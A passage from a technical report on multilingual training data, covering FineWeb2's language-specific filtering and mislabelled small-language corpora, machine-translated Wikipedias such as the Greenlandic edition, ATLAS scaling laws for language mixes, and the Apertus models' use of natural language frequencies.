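A week later, the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and the association of nonfiction writers and translators attacked the decision in Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* ("Half done is not well done, Lubna!", 2026), a title addressed to the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery. All three represent people who would receive the money. They write that Mímir established that models improve with newspapers and books, and that the two complement rather than replace each other. In their view, books supply long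 connected texts, complex reasoning, specialist knowledge and literary expression.

The Mímir results only weakly support this. Nonfiction improved results by 3.22 per cent when it was the only addition, but it added almost nothing once the newspapers were included, and fiction lowered the average score. A ministry that could fund only books or newspapers and went by the average scores would have chosen newspapers. However, the 28 tasks did not measure most of the qualities that the three organisations list, so the experiment does not show whether they are right about long texts and literary language.

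## FineWeb2: one recipe for a thousand languages, and what small Wikipedias supply

Norway's researchers could test books and newspapers because the National Library holds copies of what the country's publishers print. Most languages have no such collection, so developers who want text in them must rely on the web. FineWeb2, which Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL first published in December 2024 and described in a June 2025 paper, collects web text in more than 1,000 languages with one automated pipeline. It contains 5 billion documents and 20 terabytes of text. Developers have since trained large models on it, including Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland.

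Lin and colleagues adapted the English FineWeb rules to Traditional Chinese by hand, but no team could do that for a thousand languages. Penedo and colleagues instead wrote formulas that calculate each language's settings from statistics about its text, and chose between candidate formulas by training models on the data each one produced.

### Judging text by the models it produces

Penedo and colleagues tested each step of the pipeline by training pairs of identical models, one on text with the step applied and one on text without it. Each model had 1.46 billion parameters, and both models in a pair trained on the same number of tokens. They repeated the comparison in nine languages that vary in script and amount of text: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Most runs used about 30 billion tokens, and the runs that checked the whole pipeline used 350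 billion.

Models this small do badly on hard benchmarks, so many benchmarks cannot separate good training text from bad. Penedo and colleagues tried 197 and kept the 84 on which scores rose steadily during training, varied little between random seeds, and ended clearly above guessing. They then rescaled every score so that guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options, 33.9 per cent correct becomes (33.9 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 11.9 per cent. The scores below are averages of these rescaled scores, which is why they look low.

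### A confidence threshold for each language

To sort pages by language, Penedo and colleagues compared an older classifier covering 176 languages with GlotLID, which has 1,880 labels. Models trained on the pages GlotLID selected were better in languages with plenty of text and slightly worse in languages with little. They chose GlotLID for its wider coverage. It also has labels for unknown scripts and for noise such as wrongly decoded files, which would otherwise end up in some small language's corpus.

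Earlier corpora kept every document above one fixed confidence score, 0.7 for mC4 and 0.5 for CC100. But the classifier is routinely surer of some languages than of others, especially those without a close relative. Penedo and colleagues trained models on text selected at many different thresholds and arrived at this rule:

threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

The median and standard deviation describe the confidence scores of all the documents the classifier assigned to the language. The two constants keep the result between 0.3 and 0.9.

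In Hindi, the median score is about 0.86. The formula gives 0.683, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.18. This result is within the limits, so it becomes the threshold and removes a little over a fifth of the data. In Swahili, the median score is 0.186. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers it further, so the threshold is set to the lower limit of 0.3.

| Swahili threshold | Data removed | Score |
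|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.8% |
| 0.075 | 5% | 9.7% |
| 0.098 | 10% | 8.7% |
| 0.132 | 20% | 8.8% |
| 0.167 | 30% | 9.2% |
| 0.186 | 50% | 10.9% |
| 0.300 | 64.2% | 10.9% |
| 0.544 | 70% | 11.6% |

Penedo and colleagues describe a threshold around 0.3, which removes almost 65 per cent of the data, as the best for Swahili, but in their results 0.544 scores slightly higher. The scores are too noisy for such a small difference to show which threshold is better. In Turkish, two thresholds that removed 6.1 and 6.6 per cent of the data gave scores of 9.3 and 10.2, although the two models were trained on almost the same text.

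The rise from 8.8 to about 11 is less likely to be due to chance. Although Swahili is a low-resource language, its models improved when most of the text labelled as Swahili was removed, because documents with low confidence scores are often in another language or too garbled to be useful. Every Swahili model trained on the same number of tokens, so the models with stricter thresholds must have repeated the remaining text more often, which worked better than training on more low-confidence text.

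The formula's threshold fell inside the best range, or just below it, in seven of the nine languages. It was too lenient for Chinese and too strict for Hindi, and the score dropped by about half a point in each, which is within the noise.

### Filters and duplicates

FineWeb2's developers removed duplicates before applying the quality filters, the reverse of the usual order, to see the effect of each filter on the final text. They also recorded how many copies they had found of each document they kept.

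The filters come in the same families as those in FineWeb-zhtw, and English limits travelled badly. In two of the three families, the English limits either removed more than three quarters of some language's text or removed nothing. Penedo and colleagues therefore trained 207 models to compare ways of computing new limits, and a different method won in each family:

- **Word length and symbols:** The limit removes the same share of documents as the English limit removes in English. If the English rule on long words discards 2 per cent of English text, the German limit rises until it discards 2 per cent of German text.
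- **Line endings and line length:** The limit removes exactly 10 per cent of the reference text.
- **Repetition:** The limit lies as many standard deviations from the language's average as the English limit lies from the English average.

The first two methods use the language's Wikipedia as the reference text, so they assume that it is a fair sample of good writing.

The last step uses the recorded number of copies of each document. Penedo and colleagues noticed that the filters removed an unusually large share of documents with no copies or a great many. Pages with a moderate number of copies tended to be better, perhaps because people copy what they find worth reading. Documents are therefore grouped by number of copies. Those in the group with the lowest removal rate appear ten times in the training text, those in groups with a removal rate above the overall average appear once, and those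 in between get intermediate weights. If the filters removed 50 per cent of all documents and 30 per cent of the best group, a group that lost 40 per cent would get a weight of about five.

Step-by-step scores at 350 billion tokens are available for six of the nine languages:

| Language | Language identification only | With duplicates removed | With filters | With weighted re-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
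| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

On average, filtering added 2.0 points, weighted re-use 1.4 and removing duplicates 0.5. French and Thai gained nothing from deduplication alone.

The three missing languages, Hindi, Telugu and Swahili, are the ones with the least text. The finished Swahili corpus has 570 million words, or about a billion tokens with the tokenizer Penedo and colleagues used. A model would have to go through it more than 300 times to reach 350 billion tokens, and nearly 30 times for the shorter runs. The evidence for the complete recipe therefore comes from languages with far more text than most in FineWeb2.

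### Automatic against expert

Penedo and colleagues also trained models on rival corpora. FineWeb2 gave better results than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, counting five that had played no part in its design. For those five, the models trained on 100 billion tokens each:

| Language | FineWeb2 | HPLT v2 | CulturaX | Common Crawl, uncleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 13.9 |
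| Indonesian | 20.3 | 22.4 | 20.5 | 17.9 |
| Italian | 18.6 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| Japanese | 21.8 | 13.6 | 18.0 | 16.1 |
| Vietnamese | 21.1 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 17.1 |

FineWeb2 came first in three of the five. If the count of 11 follows the same scores, it came first in eight of the nine languages its developers had tuned it on, so the formulas may fit those nine a little better than the rest. The strongest evidence for adapting the rules to each language comes from Japanese, where HPLT v2, whose developers processed most languages in much the same way, did worse than uncleaned text.

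Specialists, often native speakers, have also built corpora for particular languages, such as ArabicWeb24 for Arabic and Sangraha for Hindi and Telugu. In some cases these gave better models than FineWeb2, and Penedo and colleagues conclude that pipelines designed by experts can still beat an automatic one. However, the hand-built Basque corpus of Artetxe and colleagues brought no gain over web crawls. A special pipeline is mainly an option for languages with enough researchers and text to make it worthwhile.

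### The smallest corpora

FineWeb2 has 1,868 separate corpora, one for each pair of language and script. Most are tiny:

| Documents | Language and script pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 642 | 34% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 752 | 40% |
| 1,001 to 9,999 | 271 | 15% |
| 10,000 or more | 203 | 11% |

Six languages (Russian, Chinese, German, Spanish, Japanese and French) supply about 60 per cent of the documents in FineWeb2. Russian alone has 699 million. Many of the smallest corpora have fewer than 20 documents and contain less text than a short book.

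Even these counts are too high where the labels are wrong. One of FineWeb2's 80 largest corpora is labeled Middle High German, the German of about 1050 to 1500. It has 3.4 GB of text, more than Swahili's 3.1 GB, and its documents average 6,000 words. Nearly all of this text must be mislabeled, since the web does not hold half a billion words of Middle High German.

During FineWeb2's development, the corpus for Dagbani, a language of Ghana with around a million native speakers, came to 2 terabytes after language identification and a first filter. That was nearly as much as the whole Mandarin corpus, and most of it was English and German. The filter required each document to contain at least two of the language's most common words, but Penedo and colleagues had drawn those words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, and the list was full of English. Editors of small Wikipedias often copy an English article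 to translate later, and some never translate it. Once the researchers had removed the English articles and made a new list, the filter discarded more than 99 per cent of the supposed Dagbani text.

The cause is the same imbalance that can fill a Scots corpus with English pages, and a formula gives its size. If x is the share of the web that is really in a language, the share of its corpus that is genuine is

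precision = (x × recall) ÷ (x × recall + (1 − x) × false positive rate)

where recall is the share of the language's real pages that the classifier finds, and the false positive rate is the share of all other pages that it wrongly assigns to the language. Suppose that one web page in a million is in the language, the classifier finds 95 per cent of those, and it mislabels only one foreign page in 100,000. The precision is then about 9 per cent. A classifier can do very well on a balanced test, with equal numbers of pages per language, and still produce a corpus that is nine-tenths foreign.

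Penedo and colleagues' remedy is a list of distinctive words for each language. A word qualifies if at least 85 per cent of its occurrences in a large multilingual sample are in that language, and a document is kept if it contains any word on the list. They applied this filter to about a third of some 1,900 languages, those where it would remove more than a tenth of the documents. Nigerian Pidgin shares most of its words with English, which left its list so short that the filter removed real Pidgin text, so they also kept pages with "pidgin" or "naija" in the web address.

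They then asked native speakers to label 2,000 random documents in each of three languages:

| Language | Genuine before word list | Genuine after | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

About 42 documents in the Gilaki sample were actually in Gilaki, and the filter kept 40 of them along with 107 that were not. The filter barely helped with Moroccan Arabic, which Penedo and colleagues attribute to unrepresentative training data for the classifier. The finished corpus has 2.4 million documents labeled Moroccan Arabic, but if the audited rate holds across them, fewer than 100,000 are in that language.

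### An earlier audit

These findings extend those of *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), which checked five widely used web corpora by eye. Its 51 volunteers labeled about 100 random lines from each of 205 language samples as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. Three of the corpora pair sentences with translations for training translation software, so the volunteers also marked wrong translations there. The other two, OSCAR and mC4, consist of ordinary text for pretraining.

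| Corpus | Languages audited | Correct lines, all languages weighted equally | Correct lines, weighted by corpus size | Languages with under half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (paired) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl (paired) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix (paired) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct line. A corpus can look clean overall even when its small languages are not. In mC4, 93 per cent of lines were correct when languages were weighted by size, but fewer than three quarters were when the audited languages were weighted equally. Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately focused on the smallest languages, so the equally weighted figures describe those languages and not each corpus as a whole. They also told volunteers to be lenient, so the true quality is probably lower.

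The OSCAR and mC4 results look much better than Gilaki's 2 per cent, but mC4 covers only about 100 languages. GlotLID's extra labels are mostly for languages with so little text online that even rare classification errors produce more mislabelled text than there is genuine text. Wider coverage has made mislabelling worse, and word lists have corrected only part of it.

The worst cases are quick to find. Kreutzer and colleagues report that a volunteer needed less than two minutes to check a sample with nothing in the right language, and that people who did not speak a language could usually check samples with a dictionary and a search engine. A sample of well-formed text could take them up to two hours.

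### Scripture as a corpus

For the languages with the least text, correctly labelled documents come mostly from the Bible. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language and script pairs, or about 70 per cent, more than half of the documents come from sites that Penedo and colleagues classed as Bible-related or as part of Wikipedia and its sister projects. Bible-related sites account for most of these documents. The real share may be higher, because Penedo and colleagues classified only the most common sites by hand, which would leave out scripture on a small church's own page.

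One reason is that missionaries and Bible societies have translated scripture into languages in which hardly anyone publishes online. Another is that the classifier, GlotLID, had only Bible verses as clean examples of many languages, so it may recognise biblical prose in those languages more readily than a football report or a text message.

A model can learn spelling and much of a language's grammar from a Bible translation, but it will see few words for things like bank accounts or vaccines. Translation tests can be narrow in the same way. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 language models on translation between English and 43 Ghanaian languages, using test sentences from a Bible website because no other source covered all the languages. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 26.9 out of 100 on two measures of overlap with the published translation. Any model that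 had trained on those web pages had already seen the answers, so its scores may overstate how well it would translate other text, such as a letter from a clinic.

Wikipedia offers a wider range of subjects, but its small editions often contain little text. Moore and colleagues cite a finding by Alabi and colleagues about a popular set of word representations (lists of numbers that stand for words) learned from Wikipedia. The set for Twi, one of Ghana's most widely spoken languages, had only 935 words. The Yoruba set consisted largely of words from other languages, including English, French and Arabic.

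### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

On 12 September 2025 a member of the Wikimedia movement's Language Committee announced that the committee had accepted a proposal to close the Wikipedia in Greenlandic, the official language of Greenland. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) gives the reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the edition had barely grown in five years. Most of its articles were short or unintelligible. Many contained nonsense from translation software, at first experimental Greenlandic programs and later tools such as Google Translate, that could misrepresent the language. A single active administrator with academic expertise in Greenlandic had been deleting this text. The committee wanted the remaining articles moved to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for editions still in development.

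The committee gave no figure for the share of machine-translated articles. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which summarises a 2025 report by MIT Technology Review, people who did not speak Greenlandic had used translation tools to fill much of the edition. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue it, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. One article gave Canada a population of 41. In geox's Hacker News thread *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a commenter quoted the administrator as saying they had found around 1,500 articles on taking over, most of them unintelligible or only a few words long, and had deleted most of them some years ago. The same commenter pointed out that an editor who did not speak Scots had damaged the Scots Wikipedia, so the problem can arise without AI.

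AI makes it easier to fill small Wikipedias with uncorrected machine translations. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were of this kind. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write articles, except for copyediting and translation from other editions. It has thousands of editors to enforce the rule, while the Greenlandic edition had one.

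The "doom spiral" of the title begins when someone who does not speak a language publishes a machine translation in its Wikipedia. Web crawlers collect the page, and developers train on it because they regard Wikipedia as clean text. The resulting model or translator reproduces the translation's errors, and another well-meaning volunteer publishes its output in the same Wikipedia. A large language has enough good text to dilute such pages, but in a small one they can make up much of a model's training text.

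The evidence for the first step is good, although the percentages are volunteers' estimates, not counts. For the second step, measurements of Dagbani show that faults in a small Wikipedia do pass into the tools that build corpora. Those faults were untranslated English, which software can detect, but faulty Greenlandic is much harder to catch. A page of real Greenlandic words in a meaningless order could pass all of FineWeb2's quality filters, although the 50-word minimum would remove very short articles.

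The claim that faulty pages make a model worse is still an inference in these accounts. The Language Committee wrote of a risk of harm to Greenlandic, and Penedo and colleagues did not test the effect of machine-translated pages. A direct test would be to train two models on the same Greenlandic text, adding the machine-translated articles for only one, and have native speakers judge what each writes.

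The loop probably also affects fewer languages than the 70 per cent figure suggests. Wikipedia has editions in about 340 languages, and its share of most of FineWeb2's small corpora is minor compared with the Bible's. The most exposed languages have an active Wikipedia, few editors and little else online. Closing an edition only partly helps them, because FineWeb2 draws on snapshots from 2013 to April 2024 and may still contain Greenlandic articles that the administrator deleted years ago.

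## ATLAS and Apertus: how much of each language to include

A developer with text in a thousand languages still has to decide how much of each to put into one model. The training budget is a fixed number of tokens, so every token of Swahili replaces a token of something else. The amount of text available also differs enormously between languages. MADLAD-400, a web corpus covering more than 400 languages, has 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 363 billion of French, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili.

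The simplest choice is natural frequency, which gives each language the share it has in the collected text. Swahili then gets about one token for every 3,600 of English. Splitting a trillion-token budget evenly among 400 languages would give each 2.5 billion tokens, and for a language with only 10 million tokens of text, training would have to repeat that text 250 times.

Most compromises use temperature sampling. If p is a language's natural share and t a number the developer picks, called the temperature, the new share is

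q = p^(1/t) / Σ p^(1/t)

where the sum runs over all the languages. At t = 1 nothing changes, and as t grows the shares become more equal. Suppose a corpus has 99 billion tokens of one language and 1 billion of another. At t = 1.43, a common setting, the small language's share rises from 1 to about 4 per cent. At 3.33, another common setting, it rises to 20 per cent, and a model trained on 100 billion tokens would go through the small language's text 20 times. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters, warns that raising the share too far may lead to overfitting, where the model learns the repeated text itself and not the language.

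A third method, UniMax, splits the token budget as evenly as possible among languages but limits how many times each language's text can be repeated. One trillion-token mix of this kind gives English 5 per cent, about fifty other languages with plenty of text 1.42 per cent each, Swahili 0.72 per cent, Māori 0.10 per cent and Chichewa 0.07 per cent. Swahili's share is 7.2 billion tokens, or about nine passes over its text in MADLAD-400.

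### A scaling law for several languages

The Chinchilla formula cannot compare such mixes, because it counts all training tokens alike. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, replaced the token count with an estimate of how much each token is worth to one target language. The team, from MIT, Stanford, the University of Washington and Google, ran 774 training experiments on MADLAD-400, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured the loss on unseen text in 48 languages. Their law keeps Chinchilla's outer form:

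L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

D_eff, the effective data, is a sum of three parts:

D_eff = S(D_target) + Σ τᵢ S(Dᵢ) + τ_other S(D_other)

The first part is the text in the target language. The second covers up to three other languages, each with its own transfer weight τ. In practice, these were the languages most often trained alongside the target. The last part groups all remaining languages under one weight.

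The function S discounts repetition. If a language has U unique tokens and the model reads D tokens of it, then S = D as long as D is no larger than U. After the first pass,

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

so the total can never exceed U × (1 + 1/λ), however often the model reads the text. The constant λ sets how fast repeated text loses its value.

Some made-up values illustrate the effect for a small language. If λ is 1 and the model trains on the 770 million Swahili tokens ten times, the resulting 7.7 billion tokens count as about 1.5 billion. If the model also trains on 100 billion English tokens with a transfer weight of only 0.05, they add another 5 billion, so about three quarters of the effective Swahili data is English. Even with a low transfer weight, a very large language can matter more than anything a developer does with the small language's own text.

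Longpre and colleagues tested ATLAS by fitting it to some of their runs and predicting the rest. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for worse ones. For models trained on several languages, the Chinchilla formula scored 0.64 and ATLAS 0.98. On the largest models, which were left out of the fit, Chinchilla scored −0.99 and ATLAS 0.89. On language mixes left out of the fit, ATLAS scored 0.66 without separate weights for each language and 0.82 with them, so it matters which languages are in the mix as well as how much text they supply. For models trained on a single language, ATLAS scored 0.92 overall and Chinchilla 0.94, though ATLAS still predicted the largest models better.

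### Which languages help which

To measure transfer, Longpre and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of a target language alone and recorded its loss. They then trained a second model on an equal mixture of the target and another language, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If it needs 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the other language has neither helped nor hurt, and the score is zero. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is +0.5. A negative score means that it needs more than 84 billion, so the other language has hurt.

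English was among the five most helpful partner languages for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and, unexpectedly, Hebrew for 11. Closely related languages helped each other, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese; Swedish and Norwegian; and Indonesian and Malay. Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language in the set.

A shared script predicted the score better than a shared language family, though both had a statistically significant effect. Longpre and colleagues suggest that languages in the same script can share tokens, which gives the model more to reuse than grammatical similarity does. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, which on the formula's scale means that a typical partner raises the amount of target-language text needed by about 11 per cent. Pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39, an increase of about 20 per cent.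 Most pairings in this matrix don't help the target language, at least for 2-billion-parameter models with as much target text as they need. Larger models did better, and the harm between poorly matched pairs shrank towards zero.

Transfer between two languages is also not reliably mutual. Across all pairs, the benefit in one direction was almost uncorrelated with the benefit in the other (−0.11). Related languages such as French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi did not.

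The matrix covers 38 languages and has 1,444 cells, but Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a hundred of them directly, all between ten large languages, of which Hindi had the least text. They estimated the rest from an experiment that needed less compute. They took a model already trained on 420 languages, continued training it on one language at a time, and recorded the effect on the others. A statistical model then turned those changes into transfer scores, with an R² of 0.85 in tests on pairs with measured scores. The scores for languages such as Urdu, Pashto and Swahili are therefore predictions from a method tested only on much larger languages. The study also treats Chinese as one language in Simplified script, so it has no score for transfer from Simplified to Traditional Chinese.

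### The curse of multilinguality

A model has a limited number of parameters, and every language it learns competes for them. Researchers call the resulting loss in quality the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training models on 4 to 50 languages with equal shares of the tokens, and fitted

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

where K is the number of languages, D the number of tokens per language, and L∞ the counterpart of Chinchilla's E. The exponent φ describes how much more model capacity each added language requires, and ψ how the need for text changes. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ is the curse, and it is mild. The negative ψ means that each language needs less text of its own when it has more company.

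ATLAS uses its fitted law to calculate how much larger a model and its training data must be to serve more languages without making any of them worse. Serving four times as many languages requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. For example, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens in each of 10 languages would need 2.8 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens to cover 40 languages equally well. That is about 6.9 billion tokens per language, 32 per cent less than before.

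Going from ten languages to forty raises the computation, which grows with parameters times tokens, 3.84-fold. Training four separate ten-language models would take 4 times as much computation as training one, so sharing a model saves only about 4 per cent. The main saving is in text, which is scarce for small languages. But the scaling law assumes equal shares and ignores repetition, and a language like Swahili, with 770 million tokens, would have to use its text about nine times to supply 6.9 billion.

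*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) found almost no curse of multilinguality when languages were left at their natural frequency. The EPFL team, some of whom also helped build Apertus, trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. English was always 40 per cent of the data, while the number of other languages rose from 25 to 400. At natural frequency, the loss hardly changed for English or for the languages already in the mix. With temperature sampling at 3.3, the loss on other languages rose by up to 0.1.

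The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so each new one greatly reduced the share left for the others. When languages are sampled at their natural frequency, the 26th to the 400th together take up little of the mix, because a few large languages dominate FineWeb2, the corpus Foroutan and colleagues used. Adding these smaller languages therefore does little harm, but it also does little to improve the model's performance in them. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the damage from temperature sampling to poor text in the smallest corpora, which fits the mislabelled pages that Penedo and colleagues found there.

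In Foroutan and colleagues' English results with 25 languages, the loss was almost identical under the two methods, 2.678 and 2.675, but the average benchmark score was 50.1 per cent at natural frequency and 43.2 per cent with temperature sampling. They attribute the difference to related languages such as German and French, which get more text at natural frequency. Models with almost equal losses can differ greatly in what they can do, and ATLAS predicts only the loss.

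How much English a mix can hold depends on whether the English replaces text in other languages. In a second set of runs, with 1.1-billion-parameter models and 30 languages, Foroutan and colleagues kept the budget at 100 billion tokens and raised the English share. Loss in the other languages was stable up to about 40 per cent English and then rose. When they fixed the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, even a 60 per cent English share did no harm. For nine Slavic languages, Russian was a better large partner language than English only when the partner made up at least 60 per cent of the tokens, and combining the two gave the lowest loss. Introducing the languages in stages instead of all at once brought no lasting benefit.

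*Language Exposure Matters* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment with 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese text. A moderate tilt towards any one of the three languages improved scores in all three compared with an equal split, but an extreme tilt lost part of the gain.

Added languages can also help after pretraining. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model further on 1,000 English mathematics problems and tested it in eleven languages. Adding Russian versions of those problems raised average accuracy from 54.2 to 57.9 per cent, while doubling the number of English problems raised it only to 55.8. The model already knew all of these languages to some degree, so the result is about transferring a skill between languages rather than learning a new one.

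### Starting from scratch or from a multilingual model

Longpre and colleagues also tested whether a developer who wants only one language should train a new model or continue training a multilingual one. At 2 billion parameters, the continued model was better at first, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The rebuilt FineWeb-zhtw has only 72 billion tokens, so by this rule a Taiwanese developer would do better to start from an existing model.

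The crossover comes later for larger models. The paper gives two different constants for the curve relating the crossover to model size, and only one matches the range just given. With that constant, the crossover for a model with 8 billion parameters comes at roughly 500 billion tokens in a single language. Hardly any low-resource language could supply that much, even with several passes over its text. The comparison depends on the starting model, which here was trained on a trillion tokens in the UniMax mix. A starting model trained on less of the target language might lose its lead sooner.

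### Apertus: 1,811 languages at natural frequency

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre CSCS released Apertus in September 2025. Its training data includes languages largely at their natural frequency. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The non-English text comes mainly from FineWeb2 and covers 1,811 languages.

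The Apertus developers put the non-English share at about 40 per cent. The published token counts for each training stage allow a rough check. If each stage drew on its sources in proportion to their size, non-English web text made up 41 per cent of the first stage and about a third of the last two, when the developers wanted more mathematics and code. Over the larger model's whole training run, that comes to a little under 39 per cent, or nearly 6 trillion tokens.

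The developers applied quality filters only to the 20 languages with the most text, because the amount of text falls so quickly beyond them. They used a classifier to keep the best third of the documents in these languages, and the best tenth in the last two stages. In the smaller languages, they kept a random third of the documents and later a random tenth, because removing two thirds of the German and Russian text would otherwise have raised the relative share of every small language above its natural proportion.

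For Swahili, which has about a billion tokens in FineWeb2, this means that about 540 million tokens, including repeats, went into a 15-trillion-token run, or about 0.004 per cent of the total. The UniMax mix would give Swahili more than ten times as many tokens in a run of one trillion.

The random cut saved very little. Ten passes through the full Swahili corpus would have used 0.07 per cent of the Apertus budget, and doing this for a hundred languages of that size would have used about 7 per cent. Repeating the smallest corpora would also repeat their mislabelled pages, but a random cut does not protect against this because it removes good and bad documents alike.

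A training mix meant to follow natural frequency can also easily miss it by accident. *TokEval* (2026) describes a mix of 30 languages whose weights followed the amount of text in FineWeb2. The program drew whole documents, so languages with long documents got more than their share. Russian ended up with 54 per cent of the non-English text instead of 33, and Chinese with 4 per cent instead of 12.

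### What the small languages gained

Before finetuning, Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the models on INCLUDE, a set of multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge in 44 languages, and on an extension that covers 45 more. Guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | INCLUDE, 44 languages | Extension, 45 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 54.8 | 37.3 |
| Apertus-70B | 57.0 | 38.5 |
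| OLMo2-32B (mainly English) | 50.6 | 37.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.9 | 37.8 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 64.1 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.7 | 44.5 |

Apertus-8B did better than other models of its size on the first set but lost its lead on the second, the extension. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that both Apertus models beat every other fully open model on both sets, but OLMo2-32B, an American model trained without a multilingual focus, scored 0.2 points more than Apertus-8B on the extension. OLMo2-32B had the advantage of being four times the size, but Apertus-8B was designed for 1,811 languages and might have been expected to win anyway. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored only slightly higher than the 8B model. It trailed Llama and Qwen models of similar size by five or six points on the extension and by more on the first set.

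The two sets cover 89 languages, so they provide no results for the other 1,700 or so. One small language, Romansh, was tested directly. It is one of Switzerland's four official languages and has six written varieties. The models translated between each variety and German, and the results were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. From Rumantsch Grischun, the common standard, into German, Apertus-70B scored 44.7 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 35.6. From German into Sursilvan, a regional variety, the scores were 15.2 and 11.9. Apertus was better in both directions, but it scored much lower translating into Romansh than from it.

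The Romansh scores do not isolate the effect of the pretraining mix either, because the developers also finetuned Apertus on Romansh examples they had prepared for the purpose. A few thousand good examples may have raised the scores more than the Romansh pages among the 15 trillion pretraining tokens did. Testing the models before that finetuning would have separated the two effects.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, from October 2026. The team continued pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger model on another 2 trillion, adding images and sound to the text. Both models improved on nearly every benchmark, and the smaller one scores higher than other fully open models of its class on tests of cultural knowledge.

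### Other models' mixes

Few developers publish enough detail to compare their language mixes. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mixes of several models by having each generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the languages in the output. This assumes that the output resembles the training text. *ÜberWeb* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, estimates from public information that multilingual text made up 12 per cent of SmolLM3's 11 trillion training tokens and 8 per cent of Llama 3.2's 9 trillion. Apertus has a far higher share than either.

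*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model with narrower coverage than Apertus, trained on about 4 trillion tokens in 35 languages. Its developers scored all their non-English web text for educational value, sorted it into three tiers and kept the best tier for the end of training. In Hernández-Cano and colleagues' tests of finetuned models, an early version of this model scored 53.7 on INCLUDE and 36.0 on the extension, compared with 54.3 and 39.2 for Apertus-8B. Apertus's wider coverage seems to have helped a little on the extension, though Apertus-8B was also trained on almost four times as much text.

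*MrBERT* (2026) gives the most detailed language mix published that year. It lists token counts for 35 languages and language varieties in the training data of MrBERT, a family of fill-in models like the Basque RoBERTa models. The total is 6.11 trillion tokens, including code and mathematics. The table shows a selection.

| Language | Tokens | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4,121 billion | 67% |
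| Spanish | 524 billion | 8.6% |
| Catalan | 26.7 billion | 0.44% |
| Basque | 7.0 billion | 0.11% |
| Norwegian | 6.8 billion | 0.11% |
| Irish | 0.64 billion | 0.010% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 0.21 billion | 0.004% |
| Occitan | 0.19 billion | 0.003% |

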